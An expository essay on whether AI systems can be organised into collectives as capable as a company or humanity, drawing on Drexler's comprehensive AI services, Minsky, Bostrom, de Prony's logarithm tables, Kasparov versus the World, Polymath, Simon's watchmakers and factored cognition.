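# Composing AI systems into collectives with the intelligence of a company or of humanity

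## What does it mean to compose AI systems into something like a company?

An AI collective is a group of AI systems that work on a shared task, with some way of dividing the work and combining the results. Interest in such groups comes mostly from the fact that companies staffed by people of fairly ordinary ability can design airliners, which nobody can do alone. If software can do what individual employees do, then enough of it, arranged well, might do what the company does or, in more ambitious versions of the idea, what a whole research field or humanity does.

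*What fully automated firms will look like*, a recent essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a company in which all the workers and managers are AIs. It emphasizes the advantages of being digital, since people can copy, merge and scale software in ways that don't work on human staff. The author is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work, and much of the subject is still conjecture.

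### The argument in steps

Most versions of the proposal rest on the same short argument:

1. Intellectual work consists of tasks.
2. AI systems can take over those tasks one by one.
3. Organisations already turn members of limited ability into a more capable whole, by dividing tasks among them and combining what they produce.
4. So automated tasks, divided and combined in the same way, could add up to a system that does what the organisation does.

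In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) calls it a truism that organisations achieve things beyond the competence of any individual. He adds the important qualification that they do this with people who have different knowledge and do different jobs, not just with many people who have the same skills.

The claim that work consists of tasks is also open to dispute. *Innovation, knowledge workers and collective intelligence*, a blog post on the economist John Kay's book *The Corporation in the 21st Century*, sets out his objection. Factory managers often gave their workers specific tasks, but firms like Apple and Google give their staff complex problems, and according to Kay, innovation comes from the interaction among those people. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that working out what to do about a problem is also a task. But if "task" covers everything anyone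 does at work, including noticing halfway through that the team is solving the wrong problem, then the claim is true by definition, and the difficult question is whether AI systems can do those tasks.

Drexler argues that advances in AI will allow people to automate all human tasks bit by bit, and that this will include the parts of AI research that people still do, since those are human tasks too. The argument is valid, but it assumes "by hypothesis" that all human tasks can be automated. In 2019, Drexler himself expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time to come. He is surely right that partial automation can speed up research a lot, but a company made of software is a more demanding goal. If software can do 95 of the 100 tasks in a process, the process still has to stop until a person does the other five.

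Most of the disagreement is about the last step, from automated tasks to an automated organisation. A list of an organisation's tasks tends to leave out the work of coordinating them, such as deciding who does what, noticing that two departments have made incompatible plans, and making the results fit together. Human employees do much of this without being asked. Drexler answers that combining services is itself a service like any other. In his account, specialised providers make up complex services, and some of them specialise in "aggregating and coordinating other service providers". He may be right, but whether AI systems can provide that service well is an empirical question, and the step-by-step argument gives no reason to expect that they can.

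### A small example

Suppose a bicycle maker wants a report on the German market for electric cargo bikes, and leaves the job to software. A planner breaks the request into four questions: how many of these bikes sell each year, who makes them and at what price, which traffic rules and subsidies apply, and what buyers complain about. Four researchers take one question each and write up what they find. A checker compares each claim in their drafts with the page it came from, and sends back any that don't match. An editor combines the claims that pass into one report.

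Each of these is a *component*, meaning any automated unit in a larger process. Components vary a lot in size. The checker might just call a language model once per claim to check whether the claim agrees with a given page. A researcher runs a search, reads the results, searches again with better terms, opens a spreadsheet, and stops when it has an answer. An *agent* is an AI model that runs in a loop like this, with tools and a task, so that it can take many steps by itself.

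The planner is the *orchestrator*, the agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts and collects the results. *Decomposition* is splitting the task into parts, here four questions that the researchers can answer separately. *Aggregation* is combining separate results into one answer or product, and here the editor does most of it.

Suppose the researcher on sales counts every cargo bike, including those that delivery companies buy, while the researcher on prices looks only at family models. Both do careful work, and the checker finds a source for every claim. The editor then multiplies the number of bikes by the average price and prints a market size that is badly off. This is a failure of *coordination*, which is how well agents combine their work. A cleverer price researcher wouldn't have prevented it, because the team already had enough *competence*, which is how well a single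 agent does a task on its own.

### Demons and mindless agents

People were designing machines along these lines long before language models existed. In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) proposed a pattern-recognition system made of simple units, called demons, that work in parallel. The fuller version of the design has four levels. Data demons at the bottom store the input and pass it on. Computational demons do calculations on it. Cognitive demons weigh the results, and each produces a "shriek". A decision demon at the top picks the loudest shriek. Pandemonium therefore has both decomposition and aggregation, though the aggregation is very crude.

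Selfridge gave two reasons for building it this way. Handling data in parallel is often easier and more natural, and a set of nearly independent modules is easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once in a complicated way. Software engineers still make the second argument today. It supports composition even if the composed system is no smarter, as long as the system is easier to fix.

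Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took the idea much further after working on a robot. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes how Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students at MIT built the machine toward the end of the 1960s. It used cameras and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks, and it took several years and hundreds of small programs to build. No single method worked well. For instance, the robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone and needed knowledge about which objects it was likely to see. Minsky and Papert concluded that intelligence comes from a great many specialised processes acting together, whereas the usual view in the field had been that a problem solver should be a "single personality", as Allen Newell put it in 1962.

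Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) develops this idea into a theory of how minds arise from mindless parts. By "agent" he meant a part simple enough to understand, on the scale of a subroutine, which is nearly the opposite of the word's current sense. Agents together make up an "agency", which we can treat as a single agent if we ignore its insides. Another program could likewise treat the cargo-bike team as a single agent, calling on it for reports exactly as the planner calls on a researcher.

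In one of his early papers on the theory, Minsky asked readers to imagine a mind that works like a human administrative organisation, with large divisions for language or long-range planning and many subspecialists inside each. Minsky (1988) argued in *ONR Final Report 1988* that specialised agencies use different internal representations and can't understand one another, so each has to exploit what the others produce without knowing how they produce it. He also argued that managing agencies have to rely on summaries prepared by their subordinates, because the full detail would overwhelm them. Large organisations rely on summaries in the same way, and information can get lost in them.

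None of this is a demonstration. Singh notes that few people have tried to implement much of the theory, and he warns against taking the word "society" too literally, because people are general-purpose while Minsky's agents are narrow specialists. That warning also weakens the argument in steps. A company may get good work out of limited people partly because each of them can do many things outside the job description.

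### Three forms of superintelligence

Selfridge and Minsky were trying to get one mind out of many parts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), was interested in systems that far exceed any mind now in existence, and he listed well-organised networks of intelligent agents among the routes to them. He distinguishes three forms that such a system could take, which *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, sets out as follows:

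- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It is especially good at tasks that break into parts which its members can work on at the same time. Adding members improves it, and so does organising them better.
- A *quality superintelligence* does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, as humans do things that other animals cannot.

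Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence requires a system whose performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", and current systems include collectives. Existing companies therefore don't qualify, however far they outperform their own employees, and neither does present-day humanity, since it is one of the systems to be outperformed. Bostrom fixes the threshold at the level of the early twenty-first century and remarks that today's humanity might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene.

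An AI collective that did everything a large corporation does would have an enormous effect on the economy, but it would not be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. This is easy to forget because people also use "superintelligent" for anything that greatly outperforms a single human, a looser standard that many organisations met long ago.

According to the reading-group notes, a collective at first seems rather worse than a single fast mind. A fast mind doesn't need a task that can be divided, loses less time to communication, and can finish any one piece of work sooner. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit faster than one. One possible exception in the notes is that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, although a single fast system could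 also try different approaches at different times. With AI, the two can be combined, since the members of a collective can themselves be fast. Bostrom thinks each of the forms could eventually lead to the others.

It is less clear how much a collective gains by getting bigger. In the discussion below the summary, one commenter claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists probably rose, so total output hardly changed. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, saying the scientific community can't absorb most of what it produces. A graphene researcher instead argued that the easy experiments are gone and each new paper takes a much harder one. The researcher also doubted that science would keep up anything like today's pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

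This was a forum argument, and the commenter had not published the data, so the figures are weak evidence. But the disagreement still matters for AI collectives. If poor organisation holds science back, AI collectives with better ways of sharing results could do far better than we do. If the remaining problems are just hard, adding members will help less, whether they are humans or AIs.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

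Drexler complained in 2019 that most studies of superintelligence picture something like a mind, a rational agent pursuing its goals. *Reframing Superintelligence*, which he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts instead from how people make AI systems and what they use them for. In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he reasons that research and development produces AI systems, and that these systems perform tasks, or in other words provide services. Research and development is itself "a bunch of tasks to automate". As people automate those tasks, he argues, the technology speeds up its own improvement, and the end point is a set of services that together cover everything.

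A service in this sense is bounded. A translation service may need to draw on a great deal of history or chemistry to translate a text well, but its job ends when it returns the translation.

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, and AI services as tiles that cover it. A narrow service covers a small region and a broad service covers a large one. Some of the broad services adapt existing services or build new ones to handle tasks that nothing else covers yet. These are slower to get started, and the user has to specify the task more fully. To find the right service for a task, the system can represent tasks and services as vectors (lists of numbers) and look up the services whose vectors are closest to the task's. Drexler points out that software already matches shoppers' queries with products this way, across databases of billions of items.

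Once the collection includes services that build new services, it is general as a whole, even if no single service is. Drexler therefore calls it "comprehensive" rather than "general". In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that most people take artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean an AGI *agent*, whereas he sees agents as products of the system, not its centre. Services also take over the tasks of AI research, so the technology as a whole improves without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler also argues that bounded services would be safer than one powerful agent.

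Drexler argues against building one system that does everything, because knowledge divides into largely separate fields. Organic chemistry and financial management, for example, have little to do with each other day to day, so merging them gains little, and a single system that handled both would have to reproduce the division inside itself, where nobody can see it. He supports this with a translation network in which one part sends fragments of sentences to a few "experts" chosen from thousands of small networks. The experts specialised during training without anyone assigning them specialities. This is good evidence that specialisation helps, but weak evidence that separately built systems will work well together, because engineers trained the experts as parts of one network.

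The proposal was controversial from the start. Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several months of conversations with Drexler, thought the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Drexler had written that it was difficult to imagine what it could even mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. A single large language model can now translate, write code and answer questions about chemistry. Looking back after four years, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted the new reality quite well, even though the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated.

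That verdict seems a bit generous, because the division of labour has survived but its basis has changed. In the cargo-bike example, the planner, the researchers and the editor could all be copies of the same model with different instructions. Drexler's main reason for dividing the work was that each specialist knows things the others don't, and that reason largely disappears among copies. The remaining reasons are more practical, such as getting the work done in parallel or having a second look at a draft.

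### A company is not a small humanity

Building an AI collective as capable as a company is a different kind of goal from building one as capable as humanity, though people who write about AI collectives tend to treat the second as a larger version of the first.

A company has a boundary, defined by who works there and what it owns. It has a purpose, or at least its managers can state one, and they can assign work, move people around and shut down projects. In an AI collective built on this model, an orchestrator takes the managers' role, and an outsider can test the collective by giving it a job and looking at the result.

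Unlike a company, humanity includes everyone and has no agreed purpose or management. It does its intellectual work through markets, science and culture. Prices carry information between people who never meet, and a scientific result spreads if other scientists find it useful, without central approval. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Human-Computer ‘Superminds’ Are Redefining the Future of Work* uses the word "supermind" for both kinds of group, and for democracies, because they can do things that their members couldn't. But dividing tasks and combining results "in the same way" as a company means copying an organisation chart, while doing so in the same way as humanity means reproducing institutions that nobody designed as a whole and nobody fully understands.

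Collectives also differ in whether somebody designs them or they just arise. Someone chose the roles and rules of the team that writes the market report. But if thousands of firms each run purchasing agents, and these agents begin to negotiate with one another, they form a market of AIs that nobody designed and that has behaviour of its own. Current speculation about advanced AI includes both kinds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions tightly cooperating masses of near-identical systems, as well as diverse specialists that organise themselves through something like market competition.

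A collective's size doesn't determine which sort it is. Somebody could try to design a collective on the scale of a scientific field, and a handful of agents with a shared message board could form habits their developers never planned. Drexler's services fall in between. Developers design each service for its task, but the set grows piece by piece, much as an economy does, with nobody in charge of the whole.

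## What can groups of people do that their members cannot?

The closest human precedent for an AI collective is a project to compute mathematical tables in the 1790s. Revolutionary France had adopted decimal measures and divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90, so surveyors and astronomers needed new trigonometric tables. The government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony to produce them, along with the logarithms of every number up to 200,000. He soon realised that he would not live to finish the work with only a few colleagues.

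De Prony, in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, recalls that he came across Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop and opened it at the chapter on the division of labour. Smith describes a pin factory there in which each worker does one small step. De Prony decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way, and divided his workers into three sections:

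- The first section consisted of four or five leading mathematicians, who chose the formulas.
- The second had seven or eight experienced calculators. They turned the formulas into starting numbers and checked the sheets that came back.
- The third and largest section filled in everything else. Its members only had to know how to add, subtract and write legibly.

### Logarithms by addition

The *method of differences* let the third section work without any mathematics. The table below illustrates it with the formula x² + x + 41. The first difference is the gap between one value and the next, and the second difference is the gap between one first difference and the next. For this formula, the second difference is always 2.

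| x | x² + x + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |

Anyone who has the top row can produce the others by adding to each number the one on its right. The second row starts with 41 + 2 = 43 and 2 + 2 = 4, and the third starts with 43 + 4 = 47. If u is the value and Δ means "difference of", each new row follows from u(x+1) = u(x) + Δu(x) and Δu(x+1) = Δu(x) + Δ²u(x), and so on for as many orders of difference as needed.

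For logarithms, no order of difference is exactly constant, but the higher ones are so small that a calculator can treat them as constant for a while. Above 10,000, the second section calculated a new starting row for every 200th number, and the third section filled in the rows between. De Prony estimated that at most 1% of the roughly 2.3 million numbers in the tables came from formulas, and the rest from adding and subtracting.

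Mistakes grow quickly under this method. *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (Roegel, 2011) shows that after 200 steps, an error in the starting value of the first difference is multiplied by 200, and an error in that of the second difference by 19,900. The second section therefore calculated the differences to more decimal places than the logarithms. It could also test 200 results with one comparison, because the end of each run had to match the next starting row, which came straight from the formulas. Two teams also did all of the calculations separately.

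Roegel also corrects some of the legend. The payrolls suggest that the third section never had more than 20 or 25 people, although de Prony put it at 70 or more in 1824 and at 150 to 200 in 1832. Perhaps two or three of them were hairdressers whom the Revolution had put out of work, though in the popular story they all were. Nearly everyone in the section did the same job on different pages, so the arrangement was not really a pin factory, and it is a better precedent for many copies of one AI model than for Drexler's specialised services.

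De Prony noticed that the most accurate sheets came from the people with the least understanding of what they were doing. But the manuscripts suggest that competence still matters when work is finely divided. Even addition left the workers decisions to make, such as when to round, and Roegel finds several different practices in the tables without a clear rule behind them. He also compares two copies of 120 logarithms from the part that the skilled calculators worked out, and the last four digits agree in only six cases. The discrepancies did no harm, because they are far beyond the 12 decimals that de Prony wanted to get right, but apparently nobody used one copy to correct the other.

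The project worked as a piece of organisation, and the workers finished the main tables, which filled 17 large volumes, in about three years. But France's paper money collapsed, the printer stopped work, and the full tables were never published. *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012) treats them as a white elephant that stood in for the land survey de Prony's office was supposed to carry out.

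In 1821, the English mathematician Charles Babbage was comparing astronomical tables by two human computers (the word then meant a person who calculates), and according to *Automatic Computation*, the discrepancies made him wish that steam had done the job. A year later, in a letter to the chemist Humphry Davy, he described a small machine that had produced a table of x² + x + 41 at 33 digits a minute. He reckoned that a full-sized engine could replace de Prony's whole third section and cut the staff from 96 to 12. The 96 relies on de Prony's inflated headcount, and Babbage never completed the engine. But his plan was a small-scale version of the argument in steps. It divided the work until the pieces were simple, then automated those pieces and left 12 people to do the parts that nobody had managed to simplify.

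Babbage also warned in the letter that independent computers who use the same faulty tables "will agree in the same errors". Doing a calculation twice therefore doesn't protect against mistakes in a source that both attempts use.

### One game of chess, 50,000 voters

Unlike de Prony's third section, the much larger group that played Garry Kasparov in 1999 had to come up with ideas. Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a single game over the internet against "the World". Each move took a day, and anyone could vote on the World's reply. Four young coaches suggested moves, but voters could choose others, and under the rules in Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999) the World played the move with the most votes. Microsoft counted more than 50,000 voters during the game. The World resigned after 62 moves.

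The World lost, but Nielsen reports in *Kasparov versus the World* that Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning, and that the balance only swung clearly his way after move 51. Kasparov said he had put more energy into this game than into any other in his career. He also read much of the World's discussion. In an earlier event, the former champion Anatoly Karpov had crushed a World team that used a different system to coordinate.

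Voting by itself doesn't explain the difference. On one move, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. A vote easily filters these out because weak players disagree with one another, as a commenter on Nielsen's essay points out. Suppose half of 5,000 voters choose at random among 30 moves, and the other half split evenly between two moves recommended by the coaches. Each random move gets about 83 votes, and each recommended move gets more than 1,300. So voting alone would have let the World play roughly as well as its four coaches, who were all much weaker than Kasparov.

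Nielsen gives most of the credit to the way one coach, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, organised the analysis. Most of the experts ignored the public forum, but Krush read it, exchanged ideas with strong players elsewhere, and built a public analysis tree, which showed the possible moves and replies along with the best arguments for and against each line. Anyone could check whether someone had already refuted an idea. On move 10 she proposed a move new to chess, and between then and move 50 the World always played the move she recommended.

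Several chess players who commented on the essay were less impressed. One argued that Krush and a few grandmasters had really played the game while the crowd followed them. He added that slow chess removes much of Kasparov's advantage, since everybody can consult books and move pieces around on a board, and that he would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters analysing together to beat Kasparov. Another had voted in the game and stopped reading the coaches other than Krush at about move 18. Bean's *Chess Dispute* also describes complaints about ballot-stuffing near the end of the game. Nielsen replied to the players that many people made small contributions, which reached the board through Krush. Krush evidently agreed, since she and Regan shared the byline of *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (1999) with "the World Team".

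The sceptics are probably right about the crowd. There is little sign that most of the 50,000 voters added much, and the only game to compare this one with is Karpov's. But even on the sceptics' account, a handful of strong players with a good filing system came close to beating someone none of them could normally match.

### A proof and a ship

In a 2009 blog post, *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers to work together in public on a research problem. The group that formed became known as the Polymath project. Its first target was a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about a kind of noughts and crosses in many dimensions, played on a board three cells wide in every direction. The theorem says that if you mark some fixed share of the cells, say 1%, and the board has enough dimensions, the marked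 cells must contain a complete line, no matter how you choose them. Mathematicians had known this since 1991, but the proof relied on tools from a distant field, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one.

Gowers asked people to post short comments with half-formed ideas rather than go away and think for weeks. After 37 days and about 800 mathematical comments from 27 people, he announced that they had probably succeeded. The group later published the proof under the name D.H.J. Polymath. Most of the work came from a small core that included Gowers and Terence Tao, both winners of the Fields Medal, so the project doesn't show that amateurs can together do the work of an expert. It is better evidence that people can build a difficult proof out of small steps that others can read, correct and continue, which matters more for AI collectives.

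The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins found a more routine sort of collective thinking on the bridge of a US Navy ship. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he describes navigation as a computation that the crew and their instruments carry out together. Close to land, the crew work out the ship's position every few minutes. Two sailors sight landmarks and report their bearings, or directions. A third logs the bearings, and a plotter draws a line on the chart for each one. The ship is where the lines cross. Two lines can cross even if one is wrong, so the crew use three. If the three lines form a large triangle instead of meeting at a point, someone has made a mistake.

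While Hutchins was on board, the ship lost power as it came into harbour and its main compass failed. For each landmark, the crew now had to add four numbers: the bearing relative to the ship, the ship's magnetic heading, and two corrections. That took three additions per landmark, or nine for a set of three. They fell behind and kept changing who did what. After a few dozen bearings, they settled into a routine of adding the heading and corrections first and reusing the total for each landmark, which took only five additions for a set of three. This routine would not have appeared on a list of the crew's tasks drawn up that morning. According to Hutchins, nobody had planned it, and the crew were following it before any of them could have described it.

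### Are some groups generally smarter?

Hutchins's crew had trained for one job. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris et al., 2010) tested whether groups that do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on others, as individuals do on mental tests. Psychologists summarise the pattern in individuals as a single factor, general intelligence. In the study, 699 people worked in groups of two to five on varied tasks, such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. A single factor, called *c*, accounted for about 43% of the variance in the groups' scores, which is about as much as general intelligence accounts for in individuals' scores.

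Surprisingly, *c* depended little on the members' own intelligence. Its correlation was 0.15 with their average score and 0.19 with the highest individual score. Squaring these gives the share of variance explained, roughly 2% and 4%. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and when they shared the talking more evenly.

If this held for software, developers could get a very capable collective out of mediocre models by arranging them well. But researchers have criticised the finding. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from this and later studies and argued that scores on the different tasks were too weakly related to support a general factor. They also pointed out that a few groups that make little effort on any task can make it look as if there is one. In *Smart Groups of Smart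 People*, Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups, which is nearly the opposite of the original result.

*Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl et al., 2021) then pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It did find a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted that factor better than its members' skill did. Two of the original researchers, Woolley and Thomas Malone, co-authored the paper, but its sample is much larger than any the critics had.

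Even if Riedl and colleagues are right, their result is hard to apply to AI. The people who sign up for these experiments differ in ability, but far less than a language model from 2020 differs from one from 2026. When ability varies little within a sample, it can't explain much of the variation in how groups perform. Collaboration could easily matter more than ability in human groups, and the choice of model could still matter far more than collaboration in groups of AI models.

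### What groups lose

But a group may not get everything its members could give. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner defined a group's actual productivity as its potential productivity minus *process loss*. Potential productivity is what the members could achieve if they combined their abilities in the best possible way. Process loss is the shortfall that results when they get in each other's way or try less hard.

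The French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann had measured such losses in the 1880s, partly by having men pull on ropes. In the figures he published in 1913, each member of a pair delivered 93% of what he could do alone. The share fell to 77% in groups of four and 49% in groups of eight. Eight men therefore did slightly less than four could have done working separately, and by the same figures the eighth man added nothing to what seven could do.

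Ringelmann mostly blamed poor coordination, because the men didn't all pull at the same instant. *The Ringelmann Effect* (Ingham et al., 1974) tested this by blindfolding people and leading them to believe that others were pulling behind them. They pulled less hard than when they knew they were alone, so some of the loss comes from reduced motivation. Companies have both kinds of loss, which is one reason they don't grow without limit. Copies of an AI model have no obvious reason to slack off because others are working, though a developer would want to check, and they could still coordinate poorly.

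How much a group loses depends a lot on the task. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an admittedly incomplete survey by an organization that studies the future of AI, collects seven studies of group performance, most of them from before 1960. Groups did better than individuals at guessing an object's weight, learning mazes, completing limericks and solving crosswords, but worse at making crosswords. Groups also did better in a game like Twenty Questions, though groups of four did no better than pairs. Groups that had worked together before were better at detecting lies than groups of strangers, which earlier research had found to be no better than individuals.

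Averaging works for weight guesses because errors in opposite directions cancel out. People solve crosswords better together because they know different words and because a proposed answer has to fit the grid. Constructing a crossword is harder to share because every new word restricts all the others and somebody has to keep the whole grid in mind. That explanation is a guess, but it fits most people's experience of documents written by committees.

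A 1932 study in the survey suggests that groups catch errors because members notice flaws in each other's ideas. Four-person groups solved logic problems much more often than individuals did. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it.

Some of these wins are less impressive than they look. Suppose one person has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle. If four such people work separately and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If the four talk and solve the puzzle half the time, they easily beat the average individual, but talking has lowered their chance of success from 59% to 50%. To learn whether collaboration helps, researchers have to compare the group with the same number of people working separately.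 Many studies instead compare it with one person, who is easier to beat.

### Records, tests and plans

The four successful groups in this section had three things in common, which the table below sets out.

| Group | Common record | How mistakes came to light | Who kept hold of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Prony's workers | Ruled calculation sheets | The next starting row; the second copy | The first two sections |
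| The World's chess team | Krush's analysis tree | Other players' refutations | Krush |
| Polymath | Blog comments and a wiki | Readers checking each step | Gowers and a small core |
| The ship's crew | Bearing log and chart | The size of the triangle | The plotter |

An AI collective needs all of these, and common records are the easiest to provide. Any number of agents can read the same file, and they can start with most of what people have published, whereas each human generation has to learn it again. But giving everybody access to everything isn't enough. Krush's tree helped because she left out most of what people wrote on the forum.

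Tests are harder to supply because they depend on the work. In all four cases, someone could check a contribution with much less effort than it took to produce. The cargo-bike report has no such check for its worst mistake, because no warning appears on the page when two researchers count different kinds of bike. A developer would have to think of that test in advance or assign an agent to look for conflicts between the drafts.

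An orchestrator can hold the plan, as de Prony did, if somebody can work it out before the job begins. Krush took on her role unasked during the game, and the ship's crew reorganised themselves during an emergency. An AI collective would need some way to do the same when its first plan stops working.

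## Can any intellectual task be split into small pieces?

De Prony could have people who knew only addition calculate his tables because mathematicians had already found a way to turn logarithms into sums. Nobody has a comparable method for writing a good novel or working out why a bridge is cracking. How much AI collectives can do therefore depends on how many tasks can be split into workable pieces and how hard it is to find the split.

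### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, a professor of administration and one of the founders of AI research, made the classic case for building complicated things out of smaller units. He illustrated it with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches with 1,000 parts and whose customers keep phoning them. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds units of ten parts that hold together by themselves, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only the unit in his hands.

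Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part. To finish an assembly of n parts, he has to add n parts in a row without a call, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. On average, he adds (1/0.99ⁿ − 1)/0.01 parts to finish one assembly, including the ones he loses. Hora has to finish 111 assemblies per watch (100 small units, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but each has only 10 parts.

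| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| Assemblies per watch | 1 | 111 |
| Parts in each assembly | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of finishing an assembly without a call | 0.004% | 90% |
| Average number of parts added per watch | 2.3 million | 1,174 |

At ten seconds per part, Hora needs a little over three hours for a watch and Tempus needs about three years of full-time work, so Hora is about 2,000 times as fast. Simon roughly estimated 4,000 because he counted a typical attempt by Hora as five parts, but most of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten. The argument works just as well with 2,000.

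Simon thought the same logic applied to solving problems, where a partial result that someone can recognise as progress serves as a stable unit. His example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, he needs only about 500. The faulty safe has just as many combinations, but the burglar can tell that one dial is right before he has set the others.

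Both examples leave out a difficult step, though. Somebody had to design a watch that can be assembled from units of ten, and the story omits how long that took.

### Nearly separate parts

The parts of most real systems are less independent than the dials of a safe. Simon's more general idea, *near-decomposability*, is that the parts of a system affect one another, but much more weakly than the components within each part do.

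He illustrates it with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

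In the short run, the rooms barely affect each other. In the long run they do, but only through each room's overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough and there is no need for one in each cubicle.

Simon compares the walls between rooms to the boundaries between departments. A factory's schedule may have thousands of entries, but the sales department mostly needs to know the delivery date. When an organisation is nearly decomposable, managers can safely rely on summaries, which Minsky thought they had to do. But if small details in one department keep changing what another should do, any summary will leave out something important.

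Simon conceded that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. He thought these were common in nature because systems built from stable parts are the ones that have had time to evolve. A similar selection effect probably applies to intellectual work. The projects that companies have divided among departments are mostly ones that divide well, so their success is weak evidence about the projects that nobody has managed to organise.

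### Humans consulting HCH

*Factored cognition*, a much bolder idea than Simon's, is the hypothesis that people or machines can do difficult thinking by combining many small contributions from workers who don't know the big picture. Ought, a research organisation that spent years on the idea, introduces it with a thought experiment on its project page *Factored Cognition*. There are some questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could answer many more if you could delegate up to 100 tasks during that time to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. The thought experiment then gives each copy 100 assistants of its own, and so on.

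The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took this to its limit by imagining a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano called the process *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

*Iterated amplification* is a way to approximate an infinite tree of Hughs, which nobody can run. In the amplification step of each round, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current AI. In the distillation step, developers train a new AI to give the same answers by itself, and much faster. Copies of the new AI then help the person in the next round. If H is the person and A[n] is the AI after n rounds, then A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

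The idea is appealing partly because developers can collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very few of what a person does in ten years. If long thinking breaks down into short pieces, short examples are enough to train on. Christiano also hoped that building a powerful system out of small steps by trustworthy workers would keep it doing what people want. He didn't claim to know how capable such systems would be, but he guessed that an AI trained to predict what Hugh would say would probably be less capable than the same technology without this restriction.

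Without distillation, the trees take a lot of work. Suppose each worker asks ten subquestions and there are five levels below the top question. The tree then has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 workers. At 15 minutes each, they spend about 27,800 hours, or around 14 years of one person's full-time work, and one more level would multiply that by about ten. The answer could still arrive within an hour and a half if everyone sends out all their subquestions at once, because the longest chain has only six workers. But 90% of the workers are on the bottom level, and they may not know what the original question was.

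### Tests with people and books

Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes two early tools for trying this out with human workers. Mosaic let participants break a question into a tree of subquestions. Relay passed a single workspace from one person to the next with a strict time limit.

Between September and November 2018, Ought used Relay for programming puzzles from Project Euler, which need some mathematical insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, and then someone who hadn't seen any of the earlier work took over. A puzzle would have taken one of these players 20 to 90 minutes alone. In total, 103 volunteer programmers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

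This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because 48 hours spread over 40 puzzles is only 72 minutes each, not much more than a lone programmer might need. Only 25 of the puzzles had more than five players. The organisers didn't rigorously compare relay with people working alone, so they concluded only that it was probably less efficient, at least with inexperienced players.

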